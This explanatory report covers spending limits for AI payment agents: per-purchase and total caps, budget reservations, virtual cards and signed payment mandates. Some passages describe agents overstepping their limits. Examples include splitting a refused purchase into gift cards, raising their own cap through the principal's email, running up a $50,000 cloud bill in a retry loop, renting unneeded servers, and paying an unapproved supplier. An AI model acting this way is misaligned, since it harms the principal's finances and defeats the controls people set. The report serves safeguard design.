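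Knight Capital's $2 million limit failed for a similar reason, since it applied to an account but not to the software that was sending the orders. A principal can fix this by listing every balance, saved card, wallet and login that the agent can reach, then removing the ones without a limit. For example, the agent can have its own store account with no saved cards and a browser profile that isn't signed in to any of the principal's accounts. The principal can also ask stores to send refunds to the original card instead of keeping them as credit.

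### Who may raise or lower the limit

Lowering a limit can't increase how much an agent can spend, so the change can take effect immediately. Raising a limit is more dangerous and should require the principal to prove their identity in a way the agent can't imitate.

AESP requires the principal to confirm with a face or fingerprint scan before any increase in a spending limit, any broadening of the agent's role or any clearing of the list of permitted recipients. Five other changes need explicit confirmation but no scan: adding a recipient, removing the restriction on hours, lowering the minimum balance, switching off the review of first payments and extending a policy's expiry date. Reductions in spending limits are in neither group. Every change, including a reduction, takes effect only with the principal's digital signature, so the agent can ask for a new limit but can't set one.

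Clearing the list of recipients needs the strictest confirmation because AESP checks recipients only if the list has at least one entry, so deleting the last one lets the agent pay anyone. Adding a recipient arguably deserves a scan too, because one fraudulent address could receive the rest of the agent's budget.

Lowering a limit can also have less effect than the principal expects, because an AESP agent can have several policies at once and a payment needs to satisfy only one of them. If the principal lowers the everyday per-purchase limit from $250 to $100 but forgets a travel policy that allows $500, the agent can still make a $500 payment that meets the travel policy's other conditions. For a temporary increase, however, the principal can add a policy that expires on Friday instead of raising the permanent limit. This avoids the problem FINRA found at brokers whose temporary increases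 never ended.

Telling an agent to stop spending does not lower its limit. In AESP, for example, the agent's policies stay in force until they expire or the principal signs a change. The protocol also has an emergency freeze, after which the program signs nothing more for that agent. The freeze doesn't recall payments the program has already signed, money in escrow or spending allowances already granted on the blockchain.

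A rule that only the principal can raise the cap works only if the agent can't pass the identity check. An agent that has the principal's password and can open the principal's email can log in to the issuer's website, receive a one-time code and raise its own cap. Requiring a scan on a phone that the agent can't operate prevents this, although Wang acknowledges that AESP's guarantees fail if an attacker controls the phone. In a company, the employee who runs the agent should not be able to raise the limit alone either, for the same reason that a broker's customer can't. Morgan Stanley's experience with Rochdale is a warning against raising a limit just because the agent has reached it. Whoever receives the request for an increase should first ask what the agent is buying.

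### Banks that keep agents out

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on October 22 that US bank customers were giving agents their login details, which most banks' guidelines forbid. Some banks had also tracked agents that contacted call centers or appeared to act independently of the customer's instructions. Morgan Stanley had begun blocking third-party agents from its platforms, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting them. Wells Fargo was also trying to contain the risks.

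Most of this came from unnamed sources, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Mills that the bank hadn't observed rogue agents on its platforms. *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (Dunya News, 2026) quotes two chief executives on the record. Jamie Dimon said JPMorgan would not let in just any outside agent because the risk to clients and the bank was too great. Rick Wurster of the brokerage Charles Schwab said his firm was blocking unauthorized agents, though not many. Cross put Schwab's figure at a double-digit number of login attempts a week. Wurster also said Schwab wanted control over authentication and "the experience", so the motive may be partly commercial.

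Mills reported that many banks can't tell whether a customer is directing the activity in an account. These banks block agents instead of capping them because a bank can't set a smaller limit for an agent if it can't separate the agent's transfers from the customer's. It can only allow the customer's full access or none. Most banks have settled on, or are moving toward, read-only access, which lets an agent see balances and transactions but not move money. Budgeting apps such as Quicken already work this way.

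Even if logins are blocked, a customer can still save one of the bank's cards in a store account and let an agent spend money there. The block does protect the bank account itself, which may hold far more than the card's credit limit and may be where the customer changes the card's settings.

### Where the comparison with brokers breaks down

No single firm can check everything an agent spends. Gong (2026) points out in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that a trading algorithm usually works inside one institution, under its risk controls, and reaches other traders through brokers and exchanges. An agent may instead buy market data from one service, pay another to analyze it and use a third to carry out a transaction. A limit enforced by any one of these services would miss the payments to the others.

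Brokers can't see a customer's trading at other brokers either. A customer with accounts at two brokers has two separate limits, which the Market Access Rule allows because each limit protects the broker that set it. An agent's principal needs a limit on total spending, because every card and wallet draws on the same person's money. One solution is to use sub-limits like the SEC's, dividing a $600 budget into $200 for each of three payment methods. The agent then can't spend more than $600 in total, but it also can't make a $300 purchase even when it has spent nothing.

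Purchases are often easier to reverse than trades. Rochdale could only sell its unwanted Apple shares at the market price, but a shopper who receives the wrong headphones can often return them for a full refund. A generous limit is therefore less dangerous for ordinary goods from a store that accepts returns. A principal has good reason to set lower limits for purchases that can't be undone, such as a nonrefundable hotel room or a cryptocurrency payment.

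Goods also vary more than shares. Every ordinary share in a company is the same, which makes the broker's price check simple, but two hotel rooms on the same street can reasonably cost $120 and $400. An agent's software could compare prices across stores, but it would first have to decide which products are equivalent, and a mistake there would produce a false alarm or miss an overcharge. A per-purchase cap avoids this difficulty because it checks only the price, not the value, so a $250 cap would allow a $240 charge for a cable worth $40.

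The Market Access Rule requires brokers to set a cap, justify the amount and review it each year. It doesn't require this of the issuer of a card that an agent uses for ordinary shopping, and the features that firms such as Walmart have announced leave the cap up to the customer.

As Cross describes them, guidelines in Singapore and a bill in the US do not require a limit on what an agent may spend. The Monetary Authority of Singapore issued the guidelines on October 7, 2026, to take effect a year later. Banks that run payment agents will have to list them in an inventory, assess their risks and show that the board oversees them. Senators Hawley and Murphy introduced the US bill on October 1. It would extend liability for computer crime to the developers and operators of agents that cause hacking damage.

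## Caps per purchase and caps on the total

To apply a total cap, a wallet, issuer or other program has to keep a running total of what the agent has spent. This takes some care because payments don't complete immediately and an agent can start several at the same time.

### The check on each payment

Let P be the per-purchase cap and B the total cap. The program keeps two figures for the current period: S, the amount the agent has spent, and R, the budget it has reserved for payments that are approved but not complete. When the agent asks to pay an amount x, the program takes these steps:

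1. It rejects the request if x is greater than P.
2. It rejects the request if S + R + x is greater than B.
3. Otherwise it adds x to R and approves the payment. Steps 2 and 3 form one indivisible step, so the program can't start checking another request in between.
4. When the payment completes, it subtracts x from R and adds the amount actually paid to S. If the payment fails or the merchant cancels it, the program only subtracts x from R, which releases the reservation.

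Here is the check at work for an agent with a $250 per-purchase cap and a $600 total cap that has already spent $300.

| Event | Spent | Reserved | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $300 | $0 | $300 |
| A hotel authorizes $150 | $300 | $150 | $150 |
| The agent requests $180 for a monitor: rejected | $300 | $150 | $150 |
| The hotel collects only $120 | $420 | $0 | $180 |
| A store authorizes $40 for a cable | $420 | $40 | $140 |
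| The store cancels the cable | $420 | $0 | $180 |

AESP, the wallet protocol with eight checks, compares the amount with the per-purchase limit first and checks the budgets last. Checking the budgets last makes sense because that step also reserves the money, and the program would have to undo the reservation if a later check failed.

AESP counts money as spent once it signs a payment. According to Wang, the program releases a reservation only if the signing fails. Once a signed payment has left the program, the agent could send it to the blockchain at any time, so even a payment the agent never sends uses up budget.

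### Two requests at the same moment

Suppose an agent has $100 left and makes two $80 requests at once. Without reservations, the program compares each request with the same $100, since neither payment has completed. Both pass, and the agent spends $160. With reservations, the program sets aside $80 for the first request, which leaves $20, so the second fails. The program has to check and reserve in one indivisible step, because if it checked both requests before reserving money for either, it would approve both.

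Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, tested this with AI agents that pay to use language models. When several sub-agents shared a budget without coordination, they overspent in all 30 trials. When a lock made each sub-agent wait until the previous one had finished checking the budget and reserving from it, they overspent in none. Khan also wrote a budget library in the programming language Rust, whose compiler refuses to build a program that uses the same budget twice. The library did no better than the lock, but a programmer can forget to add a lock.

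Khan collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets from public reports about 21 software frameworks, and traced 11 of them to this kind of race between sub-agents. The cases involve model usage, not shopping, but purchases add up against a cap in the same way.

Some designs still let simultaneous requests exceed the cap. *APEX* (2026) describes a payment system for agents that buy access to online services. The system computes the day's spending only from payments that have settled or whose payment token the agent has used. This works if each payment finishes before the next check starts, but if two requests arrive together, neither counts against the other. The SEC refused to let brokers count only completed trades because of the same problem.

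Reservations can tie up much more money than the agent spends. If the final price is unknown, the program has to reserve the highest possible price. Khan's default method reserved an average of 6.2 times the actual cost of a model call, with a median of 2.5 times. With a $100 budget and calls that cost $1 but reserve $6, an agent could have only 16 calls running at once. A more exact estimate brought the reservation close to the actual cost but delayed each call by about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds.

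### When no confirmation arrives

A payment sometimes goes through but the confirmation gets lost. If the program then released the budget reserved for that payment, the agent could spend it again. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes software for running agents. The software releases a reservation only when it has confirmed that the operation never started. If the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement, it counts the whole reserved amount as used. This prevents overspending, though the agent may lose some budget.

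The agent may also pay twice if a confirmation is lost and it tries again. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a design in which each payment has an identifier that any retry must reuse. A separate program records the identifier, the payee and a spending limit in a ledger before it asks the payment provider for a means of payment, such as a single-use virtual card. If the program crashes between these steps, some of the budget goes unused, whereas a crash in the reverse order would leave a payment missing from the ledger.

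The guarantee that follows is simple. For each identifier j, let r be the limit in the ledger, u the limit on the card and a the total that merchants have charged. The design ensures that

a ≤ u ≤ r

for every j. As long as the ledger's limits add up to no more than the budget B, the charges can't exceed B either. Fees count too. The program never removes or lowers an entry, so if a hotel charges $120 against a $150 limit, the other $30 stays unavailable. The check above would release it.

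All this depends on the provider refusing any charge above the card's limit, but certain merchants can collect more than the issuer authorized. The payments company Dakota has a status for card payments that settle without any earlier authorization. A program notified of such a charge has to add it to S, even if the total then exceeds B, and should refuse further payments until the budget has room again.

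### Many small purchases

A $100 per-purchase cap limits the damage from a single mistaken purchase, but on its own it doesn't limit total spending, so an agent could still make a hundred $100 purchases.

An agent can also split a purchase to stay under the cap or an approval threshold. If it can't pay $240 for a chair, it might buy three $80 gift cards from the store and pay with those. An agent can do this without malicious intent if it keeps looking for ways to finish its task after a refusal. A total cap limits how much an agent can spend this way, but it doesn't reveal the splitting. To detect it, the program can add up the agent's payments to each merchant over a day and compare the sum with the per-purchase cap.

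Limits per payee have a similar weakness. If an agent may spend $200 with each of five payees, it can spend $1,000 in all. Adding a sixth payee raises the total to $1,200, even though no individual limit has changed. Dakota's *Amend a mandate* therefore requires an overall ceiling, on either the amount or the number of payments, before a customer can add a payee. Replacing one payee with another counts as adding, because the new payee starts with an unused budget. Removing a payee is always allowed. AP2's mandates have a budget field that can serve as an overall ceiling.

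A rate limit caps the number of payments in a given time. It is most useful when someone is monitoring the agent, because it slows the spending caused by a fault. Wang warns that an agent with fixed operating hours could spend its whole daily budget within seconds of the opening time. With a $500 daily budget and a $100 cap per purchase, a limit of one purchase an hour would make spending the whole budget take at least four hours.

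A check for duplicates can stop a loop much earlier than a cap. The agent that orders a $40 cable every minute could buy fifteen under a $600 total cap, but a rule against buying the same item from the same store twice in an hour would block the second order. The program needs to compare the contents of the orders rather than their identifiers, because an agent that treats each order as new will give each a new identifier. Some repeat purchases are intentional, so a principal who wants a second cable could ask for both in one order or approve the repeat.

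### Calendar and rolling periods

A cap on total spending applies over a set period. A calendar cap resets at a fixed time, such as midnight on the first of the month. A rolling cap counts spending over a fixed length of time before each new request, such as the past 30 days.

With a $1,000 cap per calendar month, an agent can spend $1,000 on January 31 and another $1,000 on February 1. A rolling 30-day cap blocks the second $1,000 because the first still counts toward the cap.

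To work out how much an agent can spend before someone stops it, suppose its cap is B for each period W, it starts spending as fast as the cap allows, and the principal notices and stops it after a time d.

With a calendar cap, the agent can spend B in every period that overlaps the time d. For example, two days can't contain a whole month but they can overlap two months. In general, a stretch of length d can overlap at most d/W periods, rounded up, plus one. The worst case is therefore

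B × (d/W rounded up + 1).

With a rolling cap, the agent can't spend more than B in any stretch of length W. If stretches of that length are laid end to end, it takes d/W of them, rounded up, to cover the whole time d. The worst case is

B × (d/W rounded up).

The table applies these formulas to two monthly caps and two daily ones, treating a month as 30 days. The daily caps allow the same average spending as the monthly caps.

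| Cap | Stopped after 1 hour | Stopped after 10 days | Stopped after 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 per calendar month | $1,200 | $1,200 | $1,800 |
| $600 in any 30 days | $600 | $600 | $1,200 |
| $20 per calendar day | $40 | $220 | $920 |
| $20 in any 24 hours | $20 | $200 | $900 |

Short cap periods greatly reduce the worst-case loss when someone notices a problem quickly, but an agent capped at $20 a day could never buy $110 headphones. Systems usually address this by combining periods. An agent with a cap of $200 in any 24 hours and $600 per calendar month can spend at most $200 in an hour and $1,200 in ten days that span two months, because the lower of the two caps' worst cases applies. AESP combines rolling 24-hour and 7-day limits with a calendar-month limit. An agent can still spend twice the monthly limit around the end of a month, but the shorter limits slow this down.

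Rolling caps also have drawbacks. The program has to keep the time of every payment instead of one running total, and the principal can't easily tell when budget will become available again. Rolling caps can also block regular monthly bills. Under a cap of $600 in any 30 days, a $600 bill paid on February 1 would block the same bill on March 1, because only 28 or 29 days would have passed.

### Refunds and scheduled payments

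If the principal returns a $110 pair of headphones for a refund, the agent shouldn't necessarily get the $110 of budget back. If refunds always restored the budget, an agent could keep buying and returning things indefinitely, and each round might cost a shipping or restocking fee. Refunds can also move budget between months. If the agent bought the headphones on January 28 and the refund arrives on February 3, adding it to February's budget lets the agent spend $710 that month under a $600 cap.

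After a refund, the cautious rule is to leave the agent's remaining budget unchanged unless the principal restores the refunded amount. A program that restores it automatically should at least wait until the refund arrives. Dakota records a refund as a new card transaction, leaves the original purchase unchanged and separately records whether the refund has reached the customer's wallet.

Scheduled payments complicate a cap on the total because the agent has committed money it hasn't yet spent. Dakota's *Get a mandate's remaining budget (BETA)* subtracts these payments in advance. In its example, an agent has spent $4,500 in July and has $1,000 of payments scheduled, which leaves $14,500 of a $20,000 limit. A payment due in August counts against August's budget, and an overdue one counts against the current month. If the system can't read one of the stored amounts, it shows a question mark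 in place of the remaining budget and refuses payments.

However, the figure is only advisory. The $1,000 is not reserved, so another payment can use it first, and the scheduled payment then fails on its due date. A principal can set a separate budget for a bill that must be paid, such as an insurance premium.

### Budgets divided among sub-agents

An agent that hands work to sub-agents can share one budget with them or give each its own. A shared budget lets any sub-agent spend whatever is left, but it needs the lock from Khan's experiment. Separate budgets don't need a lock once the money is divided, but they are as inflexible as a broker's sub-limits for different exchanges.

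Every purchase has to count toward the caps at every level, as it does in AESP. *Agent libOS* applies the same rule to resources such as model calls and computing time, counting each use against the process that made it and every process above it.

Software that divides a budget among agents can have bugs. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a software library in which an agent that hands over work also hands over part of its budget, and the library subtracts that part from the parent's budget. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so a parent with $100 that gave a sub-agent minus $50 would end up with $150. That version also let agents continue after their dollar budget had run out. Sikaroudi fixed both faults in version 0.0.4.

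The check at the start of this section has the same weakness. A request for minus $50 is below any cap, and reserving it would lower R and free $50 for other purchases. The program should first reject any amount that isn't an ordinary positive number. *Concordat* now requires amounts to be finite and not negative, and it doesn't let a sub-agent have an unlimited budget for anything its parent has a limit on.

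### Services that charge after use

Caps are hardest to enforce on services that send the bill later, such as cloud computing. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes an agent that looked for errors in the accounts of a global financial-services company. When the agent came across a corrupted empty value, its tool for formatting the record failed. The agent kept trying to repair the record and made more than 15,000 paid requests to cloud services in under an hour. The charges came to about $50,000, and the agent also disrupted live transactions. No attacker was involved. Pogorelec (2026) also covered the case in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, which reported on *AI risk and resilience* (2026) by Mandiant, Google's security firm.

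Each request cost about $3.33 on average, so even a $5 cap per purchase might have let most of them through. A total cap of $1,000, checked before each request, would have stopped the agent after about 300 requests, or a little over a minute. Churchill, whose company runs its own agents, recommends combining a total cap with a limit on the request rate. A rate limit alone would not have been enough, because at 100 requests a minute the agent would have made the same 15,000 requests in two and a half hours.

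A cap on the company's card would have taken effect too late, because a cloud provider typically charges the card after the customer has used the service. The customer owes the money for whatever the agent used, even if the card issuer declines the payment.

InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes a smaller case. Someone gave an agent full access to an account at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and asked it to scan a hobbyist computer network. The agent rented five large servers, then repeated the setup several times and duplicated the servers. Its operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged the card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. People in the hobbyist community estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

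The provider's own budget tools may not be fast enough either. AWS's budget controls rely on cost data that can be up to 24 hours old, but AWS records the start of a new server within minutes. *InfoQ* recommends setting alerts on such actions instead of on spending, and blocking the agent from renting expensive types of server.

Google's caps act sooner because they use estimated costs. But Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* warns that enforcement isn't immediate, that requests already under way will finish and that the customer pays for any excess. According to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs*, the delay for Google's Gemini models is about ten minutes. At its average pace, the accounting agent would cost more than $8,000 in that time.

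Google advises setting the cap slightly below the real limit. The margin should be at least the most the agent can spend per minute multiplied by the delay in minutes. With a 10-minute delay, an agent that can spend at most $2 a minute needs a margin of $20, so a customer with a $500 limit would set the cap at $480.

If someone lifts one of Google's caps after it has stopped the service, the cap won't take effect again that month unless they also raise the amount. A person who lifts it to finish one urgent job may leave the agent without a cap for weeks.

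### Choosing the numbers

A broker must be able to justify to the SEC the limit it sets for a customer. A principal has no such duty but can use much the same evidence to set an agent's cap, starting with past spending.

Suppose that over the past year a principal spent about $400 a month on the kinds of purchases the agent will make, and $560 in the most expensive month. Most purchases cost less than $100, and about two a month cost between $100 and $150. A per-purchase cap of $150 and a total cap of $600 a month would have allowed nearly all of them.

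The highest acceptable total cap is the loss the principal can tolerate divided by the multiplier in the worst-case formula. If the principal can tolerate a loss of $1,200 and checks the account weekly, the multiplier for a calendar-month cap is 2, so the cap can be at most $600. The multiplier for a rolling 30-day cap is 1, so that cap can be up to $1,200. Checking daily instead of weekly changes neither figure, because the formula rounds both intervals up to one month. More frequent checks help only if the agent also has a daily or weekly cap.

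A tight cap also sometimes refuses purchases the principal wanted. Suppose the principal is considering a per-purchase cap of $100 instead of $150, and each wrong refusal wastes $5 of their time. If the lower cap causes two more wrong refusals a month, it wastes $10 of their time a month. It could also save up to $50 on each mistaken purchase, so it is worth it only if it saves the full $50 at least once every five months. The total cap limits a runaway loop with either per-purchase cap.

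The same comparison may support a lower total cap. If raising the cap from $600 to $900 per calendar month would avoid one refusal every six months, and each refusal costs $20 in time and delay, the saving is about $3.33 a month. The worst-case loss rises by $600, from $1,200 to $1,800. With these figures, the higher cap is worthwhile only if the principal expects a runaway agent less than once in 15 years. It would be better to keep the $600 cap and raise it temporarily for the rare expensive month.

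The chance of a fault is the least certain number in these calculations. Khan's catalog can't supply it, because it lists only budgets that failed, not how many agents stayed within theirs. A principal can instead start with low caps, record every refusal and raise a cap when most of its refusals turn out to be mistakes.

Raising a cap mid-period shouldn't reset the count of what the agent has already spent. Dakota's customers once had to change a limit by canceling the mandate and creating a new one, which started with nothing spent. Now an agent that has spent $9,000 of a $10,000 monthly limit has $11,000 left if the limit rises to $20,000. Lowering the limit below $9,000 stops all its payments until the next month, which may surprise a principal who only wanted it to spend less.

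## Virtual cards issued to agents

A virtual card is a card number without a physical card. The principal can give one to an agent instead of an everyday card number and restrict it by amount, merchant or date. It also separates the agent's payments from the principal's. Many banks can't separate the two when an agent uses the customer's login. JPMorgan Chase blocks agents from shopping with credit card details that customers have given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026) reports that Ramp, Mercury, Corpay and Sunrate are offering businesses cards for their agents.

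### From creation to closure

A virtual card's protection depends on its initial settings. A business using the payments company Stripe can restrict a card to certain countries or types of merchant, such as airlines and hotels, and limit the amount per payment or per period. Stripe's *Issuing lifecycle controls* adds a setting that cancels the card after a chosen number of payments. A business usually needs an amount limit as well, because even a single-use card could otherwise be charged a very large amount.

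Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* lists default limits of $500 a day for a new card and $10,000 for any single authorization. Under the daily default, an agent could make two $240 purchases in a day but not a third, and it could still spend $15,000 in 30 days. As the documentation is worded, the $500 default applies only if the business has set no limits of its own, so a business that sets only a $40 weekly limit on fast food may leave the agent's other purchases with no limit except the $10,000 maximum.

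The agent then retrieves the card number and enters it at the store's checkout. If the store supports payment tokens, the agent can instead use one made from the card.

When a merchant requests payment, Stripe checks that the account has enough money, the card is active and the spending controls allow the purchase. It then applies any further rules the business has written. It can also send the request to the business's own software, which might compare the merchant's name with the one recorded when the card was created. The software has two seconds to respond, according to Stripe's *Issuing authorizations*. If it doesn't respond in time, Stripe approves or declines the payment depending on the business's settings. A business that relies on its own software to check the merchant should choose to decline, because otherwise a slow response could allow a payment to the wrong merchant.

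Once Stripe approves a payment on a single-use card, it cancels the card and declines all later authorization requests. The merchant can still collect the approved payment, and refunds can still arrive, often in the business's bank account or on a replacement card. Spending on an old card counts toward the limits of the card that replaces it, so an agent can't get a new budget by reporting its card lost.

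### A card for one purchase or for a recurring budget

Ramp's *Agent Cards* describes a card for one purchase. The agent first picks one of the funds its user can access, each of which is a budget with its own spending policy. It then requests a card number for one merchant and one amount, and pays. The number expires after the first authorization or after 12 hours, whichever comes first. Ramp also blocks 13 merchant categories, including pharmacies, gambling and securities brokers.

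Mercury's card is for repeated purchases such as flights, online advertising and software subscriptions. A person sets a daily, weekly or monthly limit, and the agent can use the same number until someone freezes or cancels the card. According to Mercury's *Agent cards*, only a person using Mercury's app or website can create an agent card, raise its limit or unfreeze it, and customers can't turn these protections off. An agent may be able to create an ordinary virtual card through Mercury's software interface, but it can't retrieve that card's number. These restrictions closely match the rule that a broker's customer must not control its own limit.

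| | Ramp | Mercury | Stripe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of payments | One | No set number | Any number the business chooses |
| Amount | The amount the agent requests, within the fund's policy | Daily, weekly or monthly limit | Limit per payment or per period; $500 a day if the business sets none |
| Merchants | One merchant, outside 13 blocked categories | No merchant lock described | Categories, countries or custom rules |
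| Who creates the card | The agent | A person | The business's software, or an agent with permission |

A single-use card suits a one-time purchase, especially from an unfamiliar store, because a thief who later obtains the number can't use it for a new purchase. It works badly when a merchant needs to charge more than once, for example separately for each part of an order. Ramp's *Limits & restrictions* rules out subscriptions and other charges to a saved card. Ramp's cards also don't support 3D Secure, an extra identity check for online payments that affects purchases in places such as Europe, India, Japan and Australia.

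A reusable card suits advertising, subscriptions and services that charge by use, but an error or theft can cost the rest of the budget. The card number also stays usable for longer. Mercury warns that once an agent retrieves the number, its safety depends on the agent and the company that provides the AI. Stripe's limit on the number of payments allows a compromise, such as a card that covers 12 monthly payments for one subscription and then closes.

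A single purchase can involve two authorization requests, because some stores test a card with a small charge first. Stripe doesn't count a test of $1 or less as a payment unless the merchant collects it. Spendesk, which also provides single-use cards, warns that a test can leave too little on the card for the real charge and recommends setting a slightly higher budget. Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* (2025) generally forbid such test amounts and provide a zero-amount inquiry instead.

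### A $240 software renewal

Suppose a company approves a $240 renewal with its software supplier. It creates a Stripe card for one payment of up to $240 and adds a rule that blocks every merchant except the supplier. Stripe's *Issuing authorization rules* says such a rule can check the merchant's name or the identifier assigned by the card network. The company could find the identifier in its record of last year's payment.

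The following requests arrive in order:

| Payment request | Result | Card afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier requests $259.20, the price plus 8% tax | Declined: over the cap | Active |
| Another seller requests $190 for the same software | Declined: wrong merchant | Active |
| The supplier requests $240 | Approved | Canceled |
| The supplier requests another $240 | Declined: card canceled | Canceled |

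The first two requests don't use up the card because Stripe doesn't count declined requests as payments. The tax example shows why the cap should match the total at checkout rather than the advertised price. If tax applies, the company has to approve the extra $19.20 before the agent can renew.

The agent also has to buy the renewal at checkout. If the supplier instead renews automatically by charging a saved card, it will try last year's card, and the new card's settings will have no effect.

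### A cheaper quote from an unapproved supplier

The $190 request is a version of a case in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026). A company approves a renewal with a named supplier, and its agent finds a lower price from another seller. The purchase is within the card's limit but outside the original approval.

An agent that has learned to look for savings might reasonably treat the lower price as a success. But the company may have checked only the first supplier's security and contract terms, and the cheaper license might not be valid for business use. A spending cap can't check for either problem. The $190 payment would be within the limit on a Mercury card with $600 left for the month.

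A merchant lock stops an agent from paying a seller the company didn't choose only if someone other than the agent chooses the merchant. Ramp's card works with one merchant, but the agent requests the card and can name a cheaper seller instead. Unless the fund's policy excludes that seller, the agent would get a card that works there. The lock would still protect the company if someone stole the card number, but it wouldn't enforce the company's choice of supplier. Corpay also lets approved agents create virtual cards (Bacudo, 2026, *Corpay launches Agent Card for AI business payments*), so its customers should check who chooses the merchant.

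In Stripe's Link, a wallet for consumers, an agent submits a spending request and gets a one-time card only after a person approves it, according to Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay*. A company could do the same by having the employee who approved the renewal, or software that reads the approval record, enter the supplier's name.

### Items and sellers missing from the payment request

Locking a card to the right merchant doesn't ensure that the agent buys the right thing. The example request in Stripe's *Issuing for agents* contains the amount and the merchant's name, category, city and country, but no list of items. The business can attach its own order number to the card, which helps match a charge to a task but doesn't show what the agent bought.

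A merchant category is an even rougher guide, because it describes the seller's business rather than the item. Ramp's block on pharmacies would stop an agent from buying shampoo at a pharmacy, but might not stop it from buying medicine at a general store. Blocking more categories would also block more legitimate purchases.

If a marketplace collects payments in its own name, the issuer may receive the same merchant name and identifier for thousands of sellers. A card locked to that marketplace would let the agent switch from an approved seller to an unapproved one without the issuer being able to detect it. The company would have to check the basket for unapproved sellers before the agent pays, or buy directly from the supplier.

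### When the merchant collects a different amount

A card's settings can't stop a merchant from capturing more than the issuer authorized. Stripe's *Issuing transactions* explains that spending controls don't apply at capture and that captures of approved payments always succeed. Capture normally happens within 24 hours, but hotels, airlines and car rental companies have up to 31 days.

Card networks limit how much a merchant can collect above the authorized amount, for example to cover a tip. *Handle Overcaptures*, a document from the business card issuer Airwallex, lists limits of 20% for restaurants, taxis and hair salons, and 15% for hotels and most other online purchases that the cardholder starts. Car rental companies can add 15% or $75, whichever is greater. Airwallex has to honor these charges even if they exceed the card's limit, and they can push the customer's balance below zero.

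A merchant with a 15% allowance could therefore collect $276 on the $240 renewal. The allowance depends on the network. *Overcapture a payment*, a merchant guide from the processor Checkout.com, gives similar percentages for Visa outside the European Economic Area, but lists a Mastercard allowance only for US-issued cards at US restaurants and fast-food outlets. Mercury's agent cards run on Mastercard, and Mercury promises in its guide that an agent can never spend above the limit. That promise is probably too strong if an agent orders a restaurant meal and the final bill includes a tip.

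To keep an online purchase from exceeding $240 under the 15% allowance, the company would have to set the cap at about $208. That cap would block the renewal itself, so a lower cap makes more sense when the agent is shopping within a budget than when the price is already known.

For a purchase in a foreign currency, Stripe converts the price at the network's daily rate when it places the hold, but the amount in the card's currency isn't final until capture. A hotel minibar charge may arrive as a further authorization request, which the issuer can decline, while a tip is more likely to appear only in the final amount.

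The business can compare each final charge with the amount it approved. In Stripe's example, a merchant gets approval for $75 but collects $92, and the business disputes the $17 difference. That difference is almost 23% of the approved amount, which is above every percentage allowance on Airwallex's list. A business may find it harder to dispute a smaller increase that network rules permit. Stripe gives businesses 110 days after a charge clears to submit a dispute.

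### Charges that get past a closed or expired card

A charge that arrives without any authorization is called a force post. In Stripe's example, a single-use card closes after paying $15, then receives a force post for $5. Network rules require Stripe to process it. The second $240 charge in the renewal example would therefore fail as a new authorization request but go through as a force post, and the company might have to dispute it.

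Stripe also permits recurring charges on expired cards, so an expiry date may not stop a subscription. To stop new recurring charges, the business has to cancel the card or deactivate the cardholder.

The merchant may also collect an approved payment after the hold has expired and Stripe has returned the money to the available balance. A program that frees the agent's budget as soon as the hold expires could therefore let the agent spend the same $240 twice.

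The card network sometimes approves or declines a payment on the issuer's behalf, which is called stand-in processing. Mastercard requires issuers to use it and to set its limits no lower than the network's defaults. The issuer is liable for payments the network approves this way. A merchant lock or a $240 cap that exists only in the issuer's own software might not apply to such a payment.

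## Signed payment mandates and the card networks' agent programs

A virtual card's settings can restrict where and how much an agent spends, but they don't record what the principal asked for. Visa (Intelligent Commerce), Mastercard (Agent Pay) and Google are building systems that attach the principal's instruction to the payment, so that someone other than the agent can compare the two before money moves. AP2, the open standard that Google contributed, puts the instruction in a signed mandate.

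### Enrolling a card with Visa

A developer needs Visa's approval before its agent can spend through Intelligent Commerce. Visa has developers build with test data and complete certification before they handle real payments. The developer must also join Visa's agent registry, which lets Visa check the agent's digital signature whenever the agent requests a payment credential.

The principal enrolls each card once:

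1. The principal enters the card details in the agent's app.
2. The app asks Visa for a payment token and keeps the token instead of the card number.
3. The issuer may ask the principal to prove their identity, for example with a one-time code, in the bank's own app or by phone.
4. The principal sets up a passkey, a secret key on their phone or computer that they usually unlock with a face scan, a fingerprint or a PIN.

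If the passkey setup fails, the agent can't submit purchase instructions for that principal unless Visa has approved an exception. A code sent by email is a weak identity check if the agent can read the principal's inbox.

According to Visa's product overview, the token works only for purchases the enrolled agent makes for the principal. However, an intermediary can connect many agents to Visa under its own token identifier. It must then tell Visa in every request which agent it is acting for, so distinguishing between those agents depends partly on the intermediary sending the right details.

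Many stores block automated visitors, so they also need a way to recognize approved agents. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications* describes signed messages that let a store tell a Visa-approved agent from other bots.

### The instruction and Visa's two comparisons

In one example from Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025), a customer wants black running shoes in size 10.5 for no more than $150. The customer confirms their identity, and the agent sends the instruction to Visa, which returns an identifier for it. The agent then shows the customer some shoes. Once the customer has chosen a pair and a card, the agent asks Visa for the payment credential.

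Every instruction must include a description, an expiry time and a "decline threshold", the field for the spending limit. Bank of America's *Initiate a Purchase Intent*, which documents the same Visa request, lists a quantity and a preferred merchant as optional. The word "preferred" suggests that this field doesn't restrict the agent to that merchant. The sample request leaves the merchant's name blank and sets the threshold at $10,000. These are test values, but a developer who copied them would give customers very little protection.

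The limit applies to a single instruction, so a principal with five open instructions of $150 each has allowed the agent to spend up to $750. A cap on the card itself is therefore still useful.

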